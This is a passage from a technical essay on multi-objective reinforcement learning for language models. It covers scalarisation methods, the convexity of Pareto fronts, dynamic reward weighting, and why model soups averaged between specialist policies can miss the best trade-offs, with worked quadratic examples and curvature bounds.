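This is the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, so a policy cannot make up for a very bad score on one reward with a very good score on another. In the three-policy example, the ideal point is (0.90, 0.90) and each reward has a weight of 0.5. Each specialist falls short by 0.70 on one reward, or 0.35 after weighting. The compromise falls short by 0.40 on both, or 0.20 after weighting, so the method picks it. At equal weights, the method also picks the middle policy in the example from Bian and colleagues, where the largest weighted shortfall is 0.33 for that policy and 0.35 and 0.50 for the others. Qiu and colleagues prove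 that varying the weights recovers every Pareto-optimal policy, whatever the shape of the front.

In practice the advantage is less reliable. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared the two approaches in small simulated worlds, using a method that learns the value of each action for each objective. In Deep-Sea Treasure, a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or spend longer reaching a larger one. This version has ten undominated solutions on a front that bends inward. With 11 weight settings each, linear scalarisation found two of the ten and Chebyshev scalarisation found three. The two that linear scalarisation found were the nearest and farthest treasures. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many undominated solutions at once and uses no weights, found nine.

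The hypervolumes hardly show this difference. Linear scalarisation scored 777.7 out of a possible 801.8, or 97%, with a fifth of the solutions.

In the second world, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of object on its way to a goal. Linear scalarisation did better here, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49 and 12 distinct solutions against 9 (the paper's text gives 14 and 11). Each method used 64 weight settings, so most runs again duplicated others or found nothing useful. Pareto Q-learning could not handle a world of this size.

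One likely reason for the gap between proof and practice is that the Chebyshev scores of individual steps do not sum to the score of their total, while standard reinforcement learning relies on rewards that add up over time. The survey gives an example with two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0), where the ideal total is (3, 3). Together the steps reach the ideal, so the shortfall is zero, but a learner that scores each step separately records a penalty of 1.515 twice. Shah and Jeewa applied the Chebyshev score to one action at a time, and they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

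### Do real fronts have dents?

Randomising between policies gives a general reason to doubt that they do. Tossing a fair coin to decide which specialist answers gives average rewards of (0.55, 0.55), which dominates the compromise at (0.50, 0.50). Other odds give the remaining points on the line between the specialists. The same method works for any two policies, so if randomised policies are allowed, the set of attainable average rewards is convex. A convex set has no dents, so every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the rewards.

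*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* proves this for policies that toss the coin once, at the start, and then stick to the result. Mixing the policies that maximise weighted sums is then enough to construct the whole front, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) also states. The survey concludes that a search for the full Pareto front is necessary only when users have non-linear preferences and randomised policies are ruled out, a point its authors had not seen stated explicitly before.

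Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the attainable set is also convex for policies that randomise afresh at each step, as modern systems do. Many researchers had still believed that it was irregular for these policies. Qiu and colleagues showed that the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) restates this result. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, which holds for responses of limited length.

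A language model is also a randomised policy, because it samples its tokens. For a given prompt, its average reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability, so mixing two sets of probabilities mixes the average rewards in the same proportions. If a model could represent every distribution over responses, its front would have no dents.

Flat faces cause a different problem. Qiu and colleagues take two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), so the front is the straight segment between them. Every point on the segment scores the same under equal weights, and any other weights select one of its ends, so adjusting μ cannot reliably reach the middle. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that almost all weights lead to a corner, and that even the exact weights for a face leave the learner with an arbitrary point on it. To fix this, they add a strongly concave function of the policy's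 probabilities to every reward, which rounds off the corners and faces and leaves one best policy for each μ.

The KL penalty is a term of this kind. In the earlier example with a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores always sum to 2, so the front is flat. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the full answer when the helpfulness weight is above 0.5 and always refuses when it is below 0.5. With β = 1, the best policies for helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have average helpfulness of 0.26, 0.44, 0.70, 1.03 and 1.35. The penalty therefore also lets the user adjust the trade-off gradually by changing the weight.

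### Why a fixed network may still have them

The convexity proofs cover all possible policies, but a developer trains one network of a given size. There may be no network of that size that mixes two others.

A small example shows how a dent in the front can arise. Suppose a response has two words, and a model picks each independently, choosing a cautious word with probability t and a bold one otherwise. With rewards written as (helpfulness, harmlessness), two bold words make a full answer and score (2, 0), two cautious words make a refusal and score (0, 2), and one of each makes nonsense and scores (0, 0). The average rewards are 2(1 − t)² for helpfulness and 2t² for harmlessness. Raising t increases harmlessness and reduces helpfulness, so every value of t is undominated within this family. But t = 0.5 gives only (0.5, 0.5), while tossing a coin to choose between t = 0 and t = 1 gives (1,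 1) on average. The front therefore bends inward, and maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards selects only its ends.

A real language model conditions each word on the previous ones, so it can open with either "Sure" or "Sorry" and then continue consistently. That should make large dents of this kind less likely, though a network with limited capacity, or one where training adjusts only a small adapter, may reproduce the mixture imperfectly. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe a single language model that takes the preference weights as an input. They prove that both linear and Chebyshev scalarisation recover its entire front if the model can represent every distribution over responses and training reaches the maximum of the weighted objective for each μ. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a network with a fixed low-rank adapter.

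Their experiments, with up to ten preference dimensions, produced convex fronts, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory less than it may seem to, at least for the fronts they traced with linear scalarisation, because exact maximisers of weighted sums always form a convex front, even if the full front has dents between them.

Training can also get stuck at a policy that small changes cannot improve, even though a much better one exists elsewhere, because rewards are complicated functions of a network's parameters. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore set a weaker goal for their Chebyshev-based algorithm, which is to find policies from which no small change improves every reward at once. This problem is separate from a dent, because training can get stuck even when the set of reachable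 rewards is convex.

### A coin toss is not a compromise

Convexity concerns average rewards, which can differ from what individual users receive. In the survey's medical example, choosing a patient's therapy by coin toss may be inappropriate even if it gives good results on average. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mixture that uses one policy 65% of the time and another 35%. The mixture beats a third, consistent policy on both average returns, but the paper notes that the consistent policy may be preferable for many problems.

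The same applies to Kong and colleagues' example of a request for help with hacking a network. A fair coin toss between the operational advice and the bare refusal would average 0.605 for helpfulness and 0.485 for safety. The real compromise scored 0.65 and 0.74, so in this case the coin toss is worse on both, even on average.

If the compromise had scored only (0.55, 0.45), the coin toss would dominate it and reward weighting would never select it. Many users would still want the compromise, since half of the coin toss's answers explain how to break into a network. Dents between individual answers therefore matter to anyone who cares about each answer and not only the average, even if the set of averages has none.

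Developers can address this by scoring each response by the lower of its two rewards. The hypothetical compromise then gets 0.45, the operational advice 0.18 and the refusal 0.30. The coin toss averages 0.24, so training on this score favours the compromise. Standard algorithms can handle the score because it is still a single number per response, but it depends on the two reward scales being comparable.

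### Changing the weights during training

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to reach more of the front by adjusting the reward weights during training. They argue that fixed weights provably miss dents in the front, and that language models have such dents because rewards depend on parameters in a highly non-linear way. The first claim is correct, but the survey and the practical guide, which they cite for it, both add that the limitation disappears for randomised policies. The second claim conflates dents with obstacles to training.

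They propose two methods. The first keeps the user's weights and multiplies the weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV),

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the policy adds to the best versions so far. The factor is 0.5 when the latest version adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. But it multiplies all the rewards equally, so it changes how strongly the policy learns and not the balance between goals. The policy with the highest weighted sum stays the same, and if it was not in a dent before, it is not in one now.

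The second method does change the balance, and it needs no preferences from a user. At each step it computes the gradient of each objective, which is the direction in parameter space that improves the objective fastest. It then takes the inner product of that gradient with the sum of all the gradients, and multiplies the objective's weight by an exponential function of the result. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and if improving it also helps the others. If two objectives agree and a third opposes them, the third tends to lose weight, which is a problem for a user who cares mainly about the third.

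The main experiments trained the open model Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for correct, short and clear answers. The table compares the second method against fixed equal weights under three learning algorithms. Each entry gives accuracy, response length in tokens and a clarity score, averaged over the undominated versions of the policy.

| Algorithm | Fixed equal weights | Gradient-based weights |
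|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

The changing weights did at least as well on every measure. Under RLOO, though, fixed weights that favoured short and clear answers reached a higher accuracy of 83.0%. The first method was less consistent, beating the matching fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons.

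These gains are useful but are not evidence of dents. All the fixed weights were positive, and a policy that maximises a positively weighted sum cannot be dominated. If the new policies dominate the old ones, the fixed-weight runs had not reached the maximum for their own weights. Changing the weights seems to have improved the optimisation, for instance by shifting effort from brevity, which the model learned quickly, to accuracy, which it learned slowly.

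The goals in these runs also conflicted little. With two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers consistently lowered accuracy, and Lu, Wang and colleagues report only limited gains from their methods.

### Dents do not explain the shortfall of soups

Dents limit methods that maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, whereas a soup averages the specialists without training on any combination of rewards. The geometry of the line doesn't prevent a soup from landing in a dent, so it could reach a compromise that reward weighting misses.

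Dents also cannot explain the cases in which soups do worse, such as news summaries or captions with METEOR as one of the rewards. A policy that maximises a weighted sum is, by definition, not in a dent. If it dominates the soups, they have missed a compromise that a weighted sum can reach. Real training runs only approximate the maximum, but they aren't biased towards dents either. The explanation must lie in how the rewards change as the parameters move from one specialist to another.

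## Why a straight line between specialists misses the best compromises

Each setting of a model's parameters can be pictured as a point on a map, with the reward as the height of the ground. Training a specialist means climbing to the top of a hill. A second reward puts a second hill on the same map, with its peak somewhere else. Soups of the two specialists lie on the straight line between the peaks, so they can match the best compromises only if those also lie on that line.

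Rame and colleagues work out when this happens for quadratic hills, whose height falls with the square of the distance from the peak. Most smooth hills are roughly quadratic close to the top, where the slope is zero and the curvature accounts for most of the change in height. The assumption is therefore reasonable as long as fine-tuning moves the specialists only a short way apart.

### Round hills keep every compromise on the line

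Suppose first that each hill is perfectly round, so that its reward falls equally fast in every direction:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖².

Here θ_i is the specialist for reward i, which has reached its peak, ‖θ − θ_i‖ is the distance from it in parameter space, and η_i is the steepness of the hill. A user with preference weights μ wants the highest value of Σ μ_iR_i. This sum is also a quadratic hill, and its slope is zero at the top, which gives

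Σ μ_iη_i(θ̂ − θ_i) = 0, and so θ̂ = Σ μ_iη_iθ_i / Σ μ_iη_i.

With round hills, for any choice of μ, the best policy θ̂ is a soup, meaning a weighted average of the specialists with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This is Lemma 2 of Rame and colleagues.

The right merging coefficients are proportional to μ_iη_i, so they equal the preference weights only if all the hills are equally steep. If a user weights two rewards equally and the second hill is four times as steep, the second specialist should get a coefficient of 0.8, because the same step away from the peak lowers the reward more on the steeper hill.

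The best compromises can lie on the segment even if the hills aren't round. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) proves that this holds for two quadratic functions if both hills are stretched in the same directions and by the same proportions. This means that their Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe curvature in every direction, are proportional. When the two hills have different shapes, the segment can miss the best compromises.

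### One coefficient cannot suit every parameter

Now let the steepness differ from one parameter to the next. With two rewards, write η₁ⱼ and η₂ⱼ for their steepness in parameter j. From here on, μ is the weight on the second reward and λ is the coefficient on the second specialist. The weighted reward splits into a separate term for each parameter, so we can find the best value of each one on its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives

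(1 − μ)η₁ⱼ(θⱼ − θ₁ⱼ) = μη₂ⱼ(θ₂ⱼ − θⱼ).

The best value lies between the two specialists' values. If it is a fraction λ̂ⱼ of the way from the first to the second, then (1 − μ)η₁ⱼλ̂ⱼ = μη₂ⱼ(1 − λ̂ⱼ), and therefore

λ̂ⱼ = μη₂ⱼ / ((1 − μ)η₁ⱼ + μη₂ⱼ).

Each parameter has its own ideal coefficient, but a soup has to use the same λ for all of them. With equal preference weights, the ideal coefficient is 0.5, halfway between the specialists, for a parameter in which both hills are equally steep. It is 0.9 if the second hill is nine times as steep as the first, and 0.1 if the first is nine times as steep as the second.

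Toure and colleagues give an example with ten parameters. From the first parameter to the last, the steepness of one function rises from 1 to 100 and the steepness of the other rises from 1 to 10. At equal weights, the best compromise puts the first parameter halfway between the two functions' peaks, but the last only 9% of the way from the first function's peak to the second's.

Rame and colleagues also derive how much a shared coefficient costs. Compared with the true optimum, a soup loses

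Σⱼ pⱼ(λ − λ̂ⱼ)², where pⱼ = ((1 − μ)η₁ⱼ + μη₂ⱼ)(θ₁ⱼ − θ₂ⱼ)².

The factor pⱼ is large for parameters in which the weighted reward is steep and the specialists are far apart. Parameters on which the specialists agree contribute nothing. The best shared coefficient, λ̄, is the average of the λ̂ⱼ with weights pⱼ. The loss then separates into two parts:

(Σⱼ pⱼ)(λ − λ̄)² + Σⱼ pⱼ(λ̄ − λ̂ⱼ)².

The first part comes from choosing the wrong point on the line, and a better λ removes it. The second part, which measures how widely the ideal coefficients are spread, comes from the line itself, so no choice of λ can reduce it.

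The same algebra applies to whole blocks of a network. *OmniEVIE* (2026), which describes a model for searching across text and images, finds that using a single coefficient for all blocks adds more loss the further apart the blocks' best coefficients are. In that model, the final block, which produces the search vectors, had high curvature and a small best coefficient, while the best coefficient for the language layers was larger. Kong and colleagues likewise argue that using one coefficient for all layers limits the rewards a merged model can achieve.

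### A worked example with two parameters

In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A policy has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²,

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and each scores 0 on its own reward. The two hills are equally steep in x, but the second is four times as steep in y. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the best x is 2, halfway from 1 to 3. The ideal coefficient for y is 0.5 × 4 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.8, so the best y is −0.6, which is 80% of the way from 1 to −1.

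A soup must move x and y by the same fraction. The weights pⱼ are 4 for x and 10 for y, so the best shared coefficient is (4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8) / 14 = 5/7, or about 0.71. This is more than the 0.5 that is best for x and less than the 0.8 that is best for y.

| Policy | (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second specialist | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
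| Soup with λ = 0.5 | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best soup, λ = 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.857 |
| Optimum for μ = 0.5 | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |
| Optimum for μ = 0.51 | (2.02, −0.61) | −3.64 | −1.56 | −2.601 |

The soup with λ = μ = 0.5 falls 0.9 short of the optimum. Choosing the wrong λ accounts for 0.643 of this gap, and staying on the straight line between the specialists accounts for the other 0.257. Xie and colleagues compare only this soup with the optimum, and use the gap to argue for training the ingredients on blends of the rewards. But a developer could close 71% of the gap by changing λ, without any training, so only the remaining 29% is a reason to leave the line.

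That part is still a real loss, because every soup strictly between the specialists is dominated by some other policy. The optimum for μ = 0.5 doesn't quite dominate the best soup, since it scores 0.007 lower on r₂, but the optimum for μ = 0.51 beats that soup by 0.44 on r₁ and 0.07 on r₂. The ideal coefficients are μ for x and 4μ / (1 + 3μ) for y, and these agree only when μ is 0 or 1.

Hypothesis 2, that the soups cover the Pareto front, therefore fails everywhere except at the two ends. But Hypothesis 1, that a soup scores at least the weighted average of its specialists, holds along the whole line. A soup with coefficient λ scores −8λ² on r₁ and −20(1 − λ)² on r₂. Choosing a specialist at random with the same weights would average −8λ and −20(1 − λ), which is worse on both rewards for every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 5/7, the random choice averages −5.71 on both rewards, while the soup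 scores −4.08 on r₁ and −1.63 on r₂.

If each reward is a quadratic hill, soups score above the line between the specialists' scores, because such a hill bends downwards along every straight line. Rame and colleagues found this pattern in all their tasks, but we would see it whether or not the soups were optimal.

The loss also depends on which compromise the user wants.

| Weight on r₂ | Best attainable | Best soup | Lost to the line | Extra loss if λ = μ |
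|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −2.464 | −2.727 | 0.263 | 0.460 |
| 0.5 | −2.600 | −2.857 | 0.257 | 0.643 |
| 0.75 | −1.673 | −1.765 | 0.092 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each end of the line, the soup is a single specialist, which is also the optimal policy. Between the ends, the soups' front falls below the true one. The largest loss from staying on the line is about 0.30, at a weight of roughly 0.36. The users who lose most are those who want a compromise, the group soups are supposed to serve.

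### How large the loss can be

Lemma 3 of Rame and colleagues puts a limit on the second part of the loss. Let Δ₁ = R₁(θ₁) − R₁(θ₂), the amount by which the second specialist falls short of the first on the first reward, and define Δ₂ in the same way for the second reward. Let M be the largest ratio between the two hills' steepness in any one parameter, always dividing the larger by the smaller. The best soup then falls short of the optimum by at most

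μ²(1 − μ)²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / [(μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M)((1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂)].

The formula looks forbidding, but the proof is short. The loss from the line is the variance of the ideal coefficients (with weights pⱼ) times the sum of the pⱼ, which equals (1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂. Since no steepness ratio exceeds M, every ideal coefficient lies between

a = μ / ((1 − μ)M + μ) and b = μM / ((1 − μ) + μM).

A quantity that stays between a and b and has mean λ̄ has a variance of at most (b − λ̄)(λ̄ − a) (the Bhatia–Davis inequality). Multiplying this by the sum of the pⱼ gives the bound.

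In the worked example, M = 4, Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20. The ideal coefficients must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, their mean is 5/7, and the pⱼ sum to 14. The bound is (0.8 − 0.714) × (0.714 − 0.2) × 14, or about 0.617, more than twice the actual loss of 0.257. The bound is loose because it allows for a parameter in which the first hill is four times as steep as the second, and the example has no such parameter. With the true range of 0.5 to 0.8, the same calculation gives exactly the actual loss.

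If M = 1, the hills have the same shape, the bound is zero and some soup is optimal. When the rewards are scaled so that each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, the best soup at equal weights scores 0.75 whatever M is. The bound allows the optimum to score up to 0.778 when M = 2 and up to 0.917 when M = 10. So as the hills' shapes diverge, better compromises can appear off the line between the specialists.

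A policy with two parameters reaches the limit for M = 10. Its two rewards peak at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is ten times as steep in the parameter that its own specialist raised to 1. The equal soup is (0.5, 0.5), which dilutes each specialist's change by half. The optimum is (0.91, 0.91), which keeps most of both changes and scores 0.917 on each reward. One policy can score this well on both because the rewards depend mainly on different parameters. The larger merging coefficients used for K2-Horizon avoid the kind of dilution that averaging causes.

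For a large network, the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. M is a maximum over every parameter, so a single extreme parameter among billions can set it, even if the specialists barely differ on that parameter. As M grows without limit, the bound approaches the distance between the best soup and a perfect score on both rewards, which is a trivial bound.

### Where conflict enters

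Rame and colleagues use the lemma to explain why soups do worse when rewards are opposed. They argue that more diverse rewards have Hessians that differ more, which raises M and loosens the bound. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. If two rewards are round, equally steep hills with distant peaks, each specialist does terribly on the other's reward, yet M is still 1 and the soups contain every best compromise.

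Conflict between the rewards is tied more firmly to the bound through Δ₁ and Δ₂, which measure how much of one reward a developer gives up by training on the other. That is almost the definition of conflict. If both double while M stays the same, the bound doubles. Conflict therefore magnifies the loss caused by a difference in shape, but causes none by itself. When the rewards largely agree, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are small, so the loss is small even if the hills have very different shapes. This fits the good results of soups on similar rewards.

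The KL penalty should help for the same reason. Close to the initial model, KL divergence is roughly a quadratic function of the parameters, so the penalty adds the same curvature to every reward. If two rewards have curvatures of 1 and 10 along some parameter and the penalty adds 10 to each, the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.8. A larger penalty coefficient β also keeps the specialists closer together. But the benefit applies to the rewards after the penalty is subtracted, and published fronts often show the rewards without subtracting it.

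### Does allowing for curvature help in practice?

If differences in curvature explain much of the shortfall, a merge that accounts for curvature should beat a plain average. Rame and colleagues suggest combining soups with an existing method that weights each parameter by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameter affects the model's predictions and serves as an estimate of curvature. They see the computation this requires for billions of parameters as the main obstacle.

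*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023) derives a similar rule, which weights each model's change in proportion to its curvature. It also shows that plain averaging ignores differences in curvature. But when *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tested this rule, the curvature-based merges were only slightly more accurate than plain averaging.

*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) tests the link more directly. Its theory predicts that the gain from using curvature depends on how much the tasks' curvatures differ. At every setting on three networks, its curvature-based method beat one that ignores curvature. However, the gain was smallest on the image model ViT-L/14, which had the largest differences in curvature. The paper attributes this to the simpler method already being within 3.7% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, which left little room for improvement.

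These tests merged models for separate tasks and did not trace trade-offs between opposed rewards, so they provide little evidence about the hardest cases for soups. They do suggest that the loss from using a shared coefficient is often modest when the tasks are compatible. But curvature estimates that treat each parameter separately are crude, so a small gain from using them does not prove that staying on the straight line loses little.

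### A flat set against a curved one

The argument can be made geometrically for any number of rewards, using the Pareto set, the parameter settings that produce the Pareto front. For two quadratic rewards, Toure and colleagues prove that this set is a smooth curve from one specialist to the other. The curve is straight when the rewards' Hessians are proportional, but it generally bends.

The set of best compromises, called the Pareto set, can bend sharply. *Ensuring smoothly navigable approximation sets by Bezier curve parameterizations* (2020), a paper on planning radiation treatment, uses a test problem with two costs to minimise, (x₁ − 1)² + 0.01x₂² and x₁² + (x₂ − 1)². The first is lowest at (1, 0) and the second at (0, 1). The first cost hardly depends on x₂, so the best compromise at equal weights is (0.5, 0.99), far from (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between the two minima. Moving from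 the midpoint to this compromise halves the second cost, from 0.50 to 0.25, and raises the first only from 0.253 to 0.260. The paper approximates the Pareto set with Bezier curves, and the approximation improves with more control points.

Toure and colleagues also prove that, for two quadratic rewards of this kind, the front never curves inward, no matter how curved the Pareto set is. Reward weighting can therefore reach every point on the front, so only the soups miss trade-offs in this model.

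With three specialists, the soups fill a flat triangle whose corners are the specialists. With four they fill a tetrahedron, and in general a flat simplex, the equivalent shape for N corners. The exact Pareto set for any number of quadratic rewards appears in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, by Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026). It consists of the points

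θ̂ = (Σ μ_iH_i)⁻¹ Σ μ_iH_iθ_i

for all preference weights μ, where H_i is the matrix that describes the curvature of reward i. This too is an average of the specialists, but with matrices as weights, so it can mix them differently in every direction. A soup uses one number per specialist. The two coincide for every μ when the matrices are proportional, and then the Pareto set is the flat simplex.

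*Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems* (Hamada, Hayano and colleagues, 2019) goes beyond quadratics to rewards that curve downwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Under a further condition on the rewards' slopes, the Pareto set is a simplex that may be curved. Its corners are the specialists, each edge holds the best compromises between two rewards, and each face holds those for a larger subset. With three rewards, the soups' triangle therefore has the same corners as the Pareto set, but its edges and interior can differ.

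With N rewards, the set of soups and the set of best compromises both have N − 1 dimensions, so the soups have enough adjustable coefficients. A finer grid of merging coefficients only adds points on the same flat shape. To reach the best compromises, a developer has to curve that shape or replace it, for instance by adding policies trained on blended rewards.

The gap between the best soup and the optimum can widen as rewards are added. Consider a version of the earlier example, still with M = 10, that has three parameters and three rewards, each ten times as steep in its own parameter as in the other two. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best soup keeps a third of each specialist's change, while the optimum keeps 83%. On a scale where each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the others, the soup scores 0.58 on every reward and the optimum scores 0.85. With two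 rewards, the soup scored 0.75 and the optimum 0.92.

### What the quadratic picture leaves out

Giving each parameter its own steepness assumes that the parameters do not interact. Suppose that R₁ = −(x² + y² + 1.8xy) and R₂ = −(x − 1)² − y². The specialists are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the best compromise with equal weights on the two rewards is about (0.63, −0.28). It scores −0.15 on R₁ and −0.22 on R₂, so it dominates the equal soup, which scores −0.25 on both. Lemma 3 still applies here, as Rame and colleagues note, because the two reward surfaces share a set of axes, but those axes are combinations of x and y. Since y is 0 for both specialists, even a merge with a separate coefficient for each parameter would leave it at 0 and miss the optimum.

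The curvature of a real objective also changes from place to place, unlike that of a quadratic hill. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained the open model Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on code, then mathematics, then general questions. They measured the curvature of the mathematics objective along part of the change that the last stage made to the weights. At the end of the mathematics stage, this curvature was 4.5 and 7.4 times that along two random directions. It had grown about fivefold after 150 steps on general questions, and later in that stage it turned negative, so the objective was no longer hill-shaped along that direction. These figures come from single training runs, and their absolute size depends on the step used in the measurement, but a change of sign is hard to explain with a single quadratic hill.

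The model also assumes that each specialist has reached the maximum of its own reward. If so, each reward should level off as λ moves the soup toward that reward's specialist, and an equal soup should keep exactly three quarters of each specialist's advantage over the other. In the captioning experiments of Rame and colleagues, ROUGE did follow a quadratic curve between the BLEU1 and ROUGE specialists, but BLEU1 followed a straight line, on which an equal soup keeps only half of the advantage. A reward that is still rising at its own specialist suggests that training stopped before reaching the maximum.

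*MAP* (2024) needs a weaker assumption. It scores a sample of merged models, fits a quadratic function of the merging coefficients to each score, and searches the fitted functions for the best trade-offs. This requires no gradients and no knowledge of the curvature in individual parameters. But it searches only among merged models, so it can correct a poor coefficient but cannot find a compromise outside the flat set of weights that merging can reach.

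Some of the geometry also holds for rewards that aren't quadratic. Toure and colleagues show that replacing a reward with any strictly increasing function of it leaves the Pareto set unchanged. A reward can therefore flatten out far from its peak, as a bell curve does, without moving the best compromises. But Hypothesis 1 can fail after such a change. Take two round, bell-shaped rewards, R_i = exp(−‖θ − θ_i‖²). The Pareto set is still the segment between the specialists, so Hypothesis 2 holds for any distance between them. If they are 1 apart, the equal soup scores 0.78 on both rewards, while a coin toss between the specialists averages 0.68. If they are 4 apart, the coin toss still averages 0.5, but the soup scores 0.02 because it is far from both peaks.

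## When interpolated models stop working

Merging two models can produce one that writes nonsense or lacks a skill both of them had. This failure can be as bad as that of the equal soup for two bell-shaped rewards with distant peaks. Rame and colleagues suspected that strongly opposed rewards might cause it, but later evidence points more to how much training the models share and how far their weights move afterwards than to conflict between the rewards.

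### What connectivity requires

Researchers usually define linear mode connectivity for a single loss ℓ, a number that training tries to lower. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call two models connected if, for every α between 0 and 1,

ℓ((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) ≤ max(ℓ(θ₁), ℓ(θ₂)) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds that of the worse model. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which interpolates between an instruction-following model and a reasoning model, also compares with the worse of the two.

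Hypothesis 1 of Rame and colleagues is stricter, because it requires the soup to score at least the weighted average of the specialists' scores. The difference hardly matters for two models that are equally good at one task, but it matters a great deal for specialists. If they score (0.90, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.90), as before, an equal-weight soup at (0.25, 0.25) has no barrier under the looser definition, because the worse specialist scores only 0.20 on each reward. Under Hypothesis 1, the soup would need at least 0.55 on both. A report that two models are connected in the looser sense therefore tells a developer with conflicting rewards only that the soup is no worse on each reward than the specialist trained for the other.

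### Why the average of two good networks can be useless

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes, but averaging the original and reordered weights can. For example, a network that adds two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), computes |x|. Its incoming weights are (1, −1). Swapping the units changes these weights to (−1, 1), but the network still computes |x|. The average of the two sets is (0, 0), so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

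Larger networks have far more of these equivalent arrangements. With L hidden layers of n units each, Song and Zheng count (n!)^L orderings that leave the function unchanged, or about 3.6 million for one layer of ten units. Two networks that start from different random parameters are unlikely to settle on the same ordering, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between such networks often has a severe loss barrier. Song and Zheng also describe earlier work that joined independently trained networks by curved paths along which the loss stayed low, so good networks can be connected even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier.

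Developers can make straight-line interpolation between networks work in two known ways. One is to reorder the units of one network to match those of the other before averaging. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) extends this to collections of networks with different starting points. Even after reordering, the merged units can produce outputs with the wrong average or spread, and Song and Zheng report that rescaling those outputs lowers the barrier further. Some barriers therefore come from a mismatch that a developer can correct. The other way, which soups rely on, is to let the models share part of their training.

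### What shared pre-training contributes

Fine-tuning from a common checkpoint helps because pre-training has already given each unit a role, and a short run seldom changes it. Corresponding parameters in the two specialists then still do related jobs. The specialists also stay close together, which limits the possible damage. If C is the largest curvature of a reward in any direction, the equal soup falls short of the specialists' average on that reward by at most

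(C/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. Song and Zheng state the result for models whose training has levelled off, but the proof requires only the limit on curvature. The result can therefore apply to soups, even though a harmlessness specialist is nowhere near a maximum of helpfulness.

The formula gives the largest possible shortfall, which can exceed the actual one. For two bell-shaped rewards with peaks 2 apart, the largest upward curvature, C, is 0.89, so the formula allows a shortfall of up to 0.45, but the actual shortfall is 0.14. For a large network, nobody knows C, and it could be very large.

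The evidence for shared training is mostly indirect. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that work on linear connectivity typically uses matched units or copies that split off from one partly trained network, rather than independently trained models. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) adapted language models that keep learning from new domains to the same classification task and found no significant drop in performance when interpolating between them.

 

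*Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) comes closer to soups because it tracked the losses of two tasks. It started from a network that had learned one task, then trained one copy on the next task alone and another on both. For rotated digits and small photographs, the losses stayed low along the straight lines from the other two networks to the copy trained on both. But that copy was already good at both tasks, so neither line joined two specialists.

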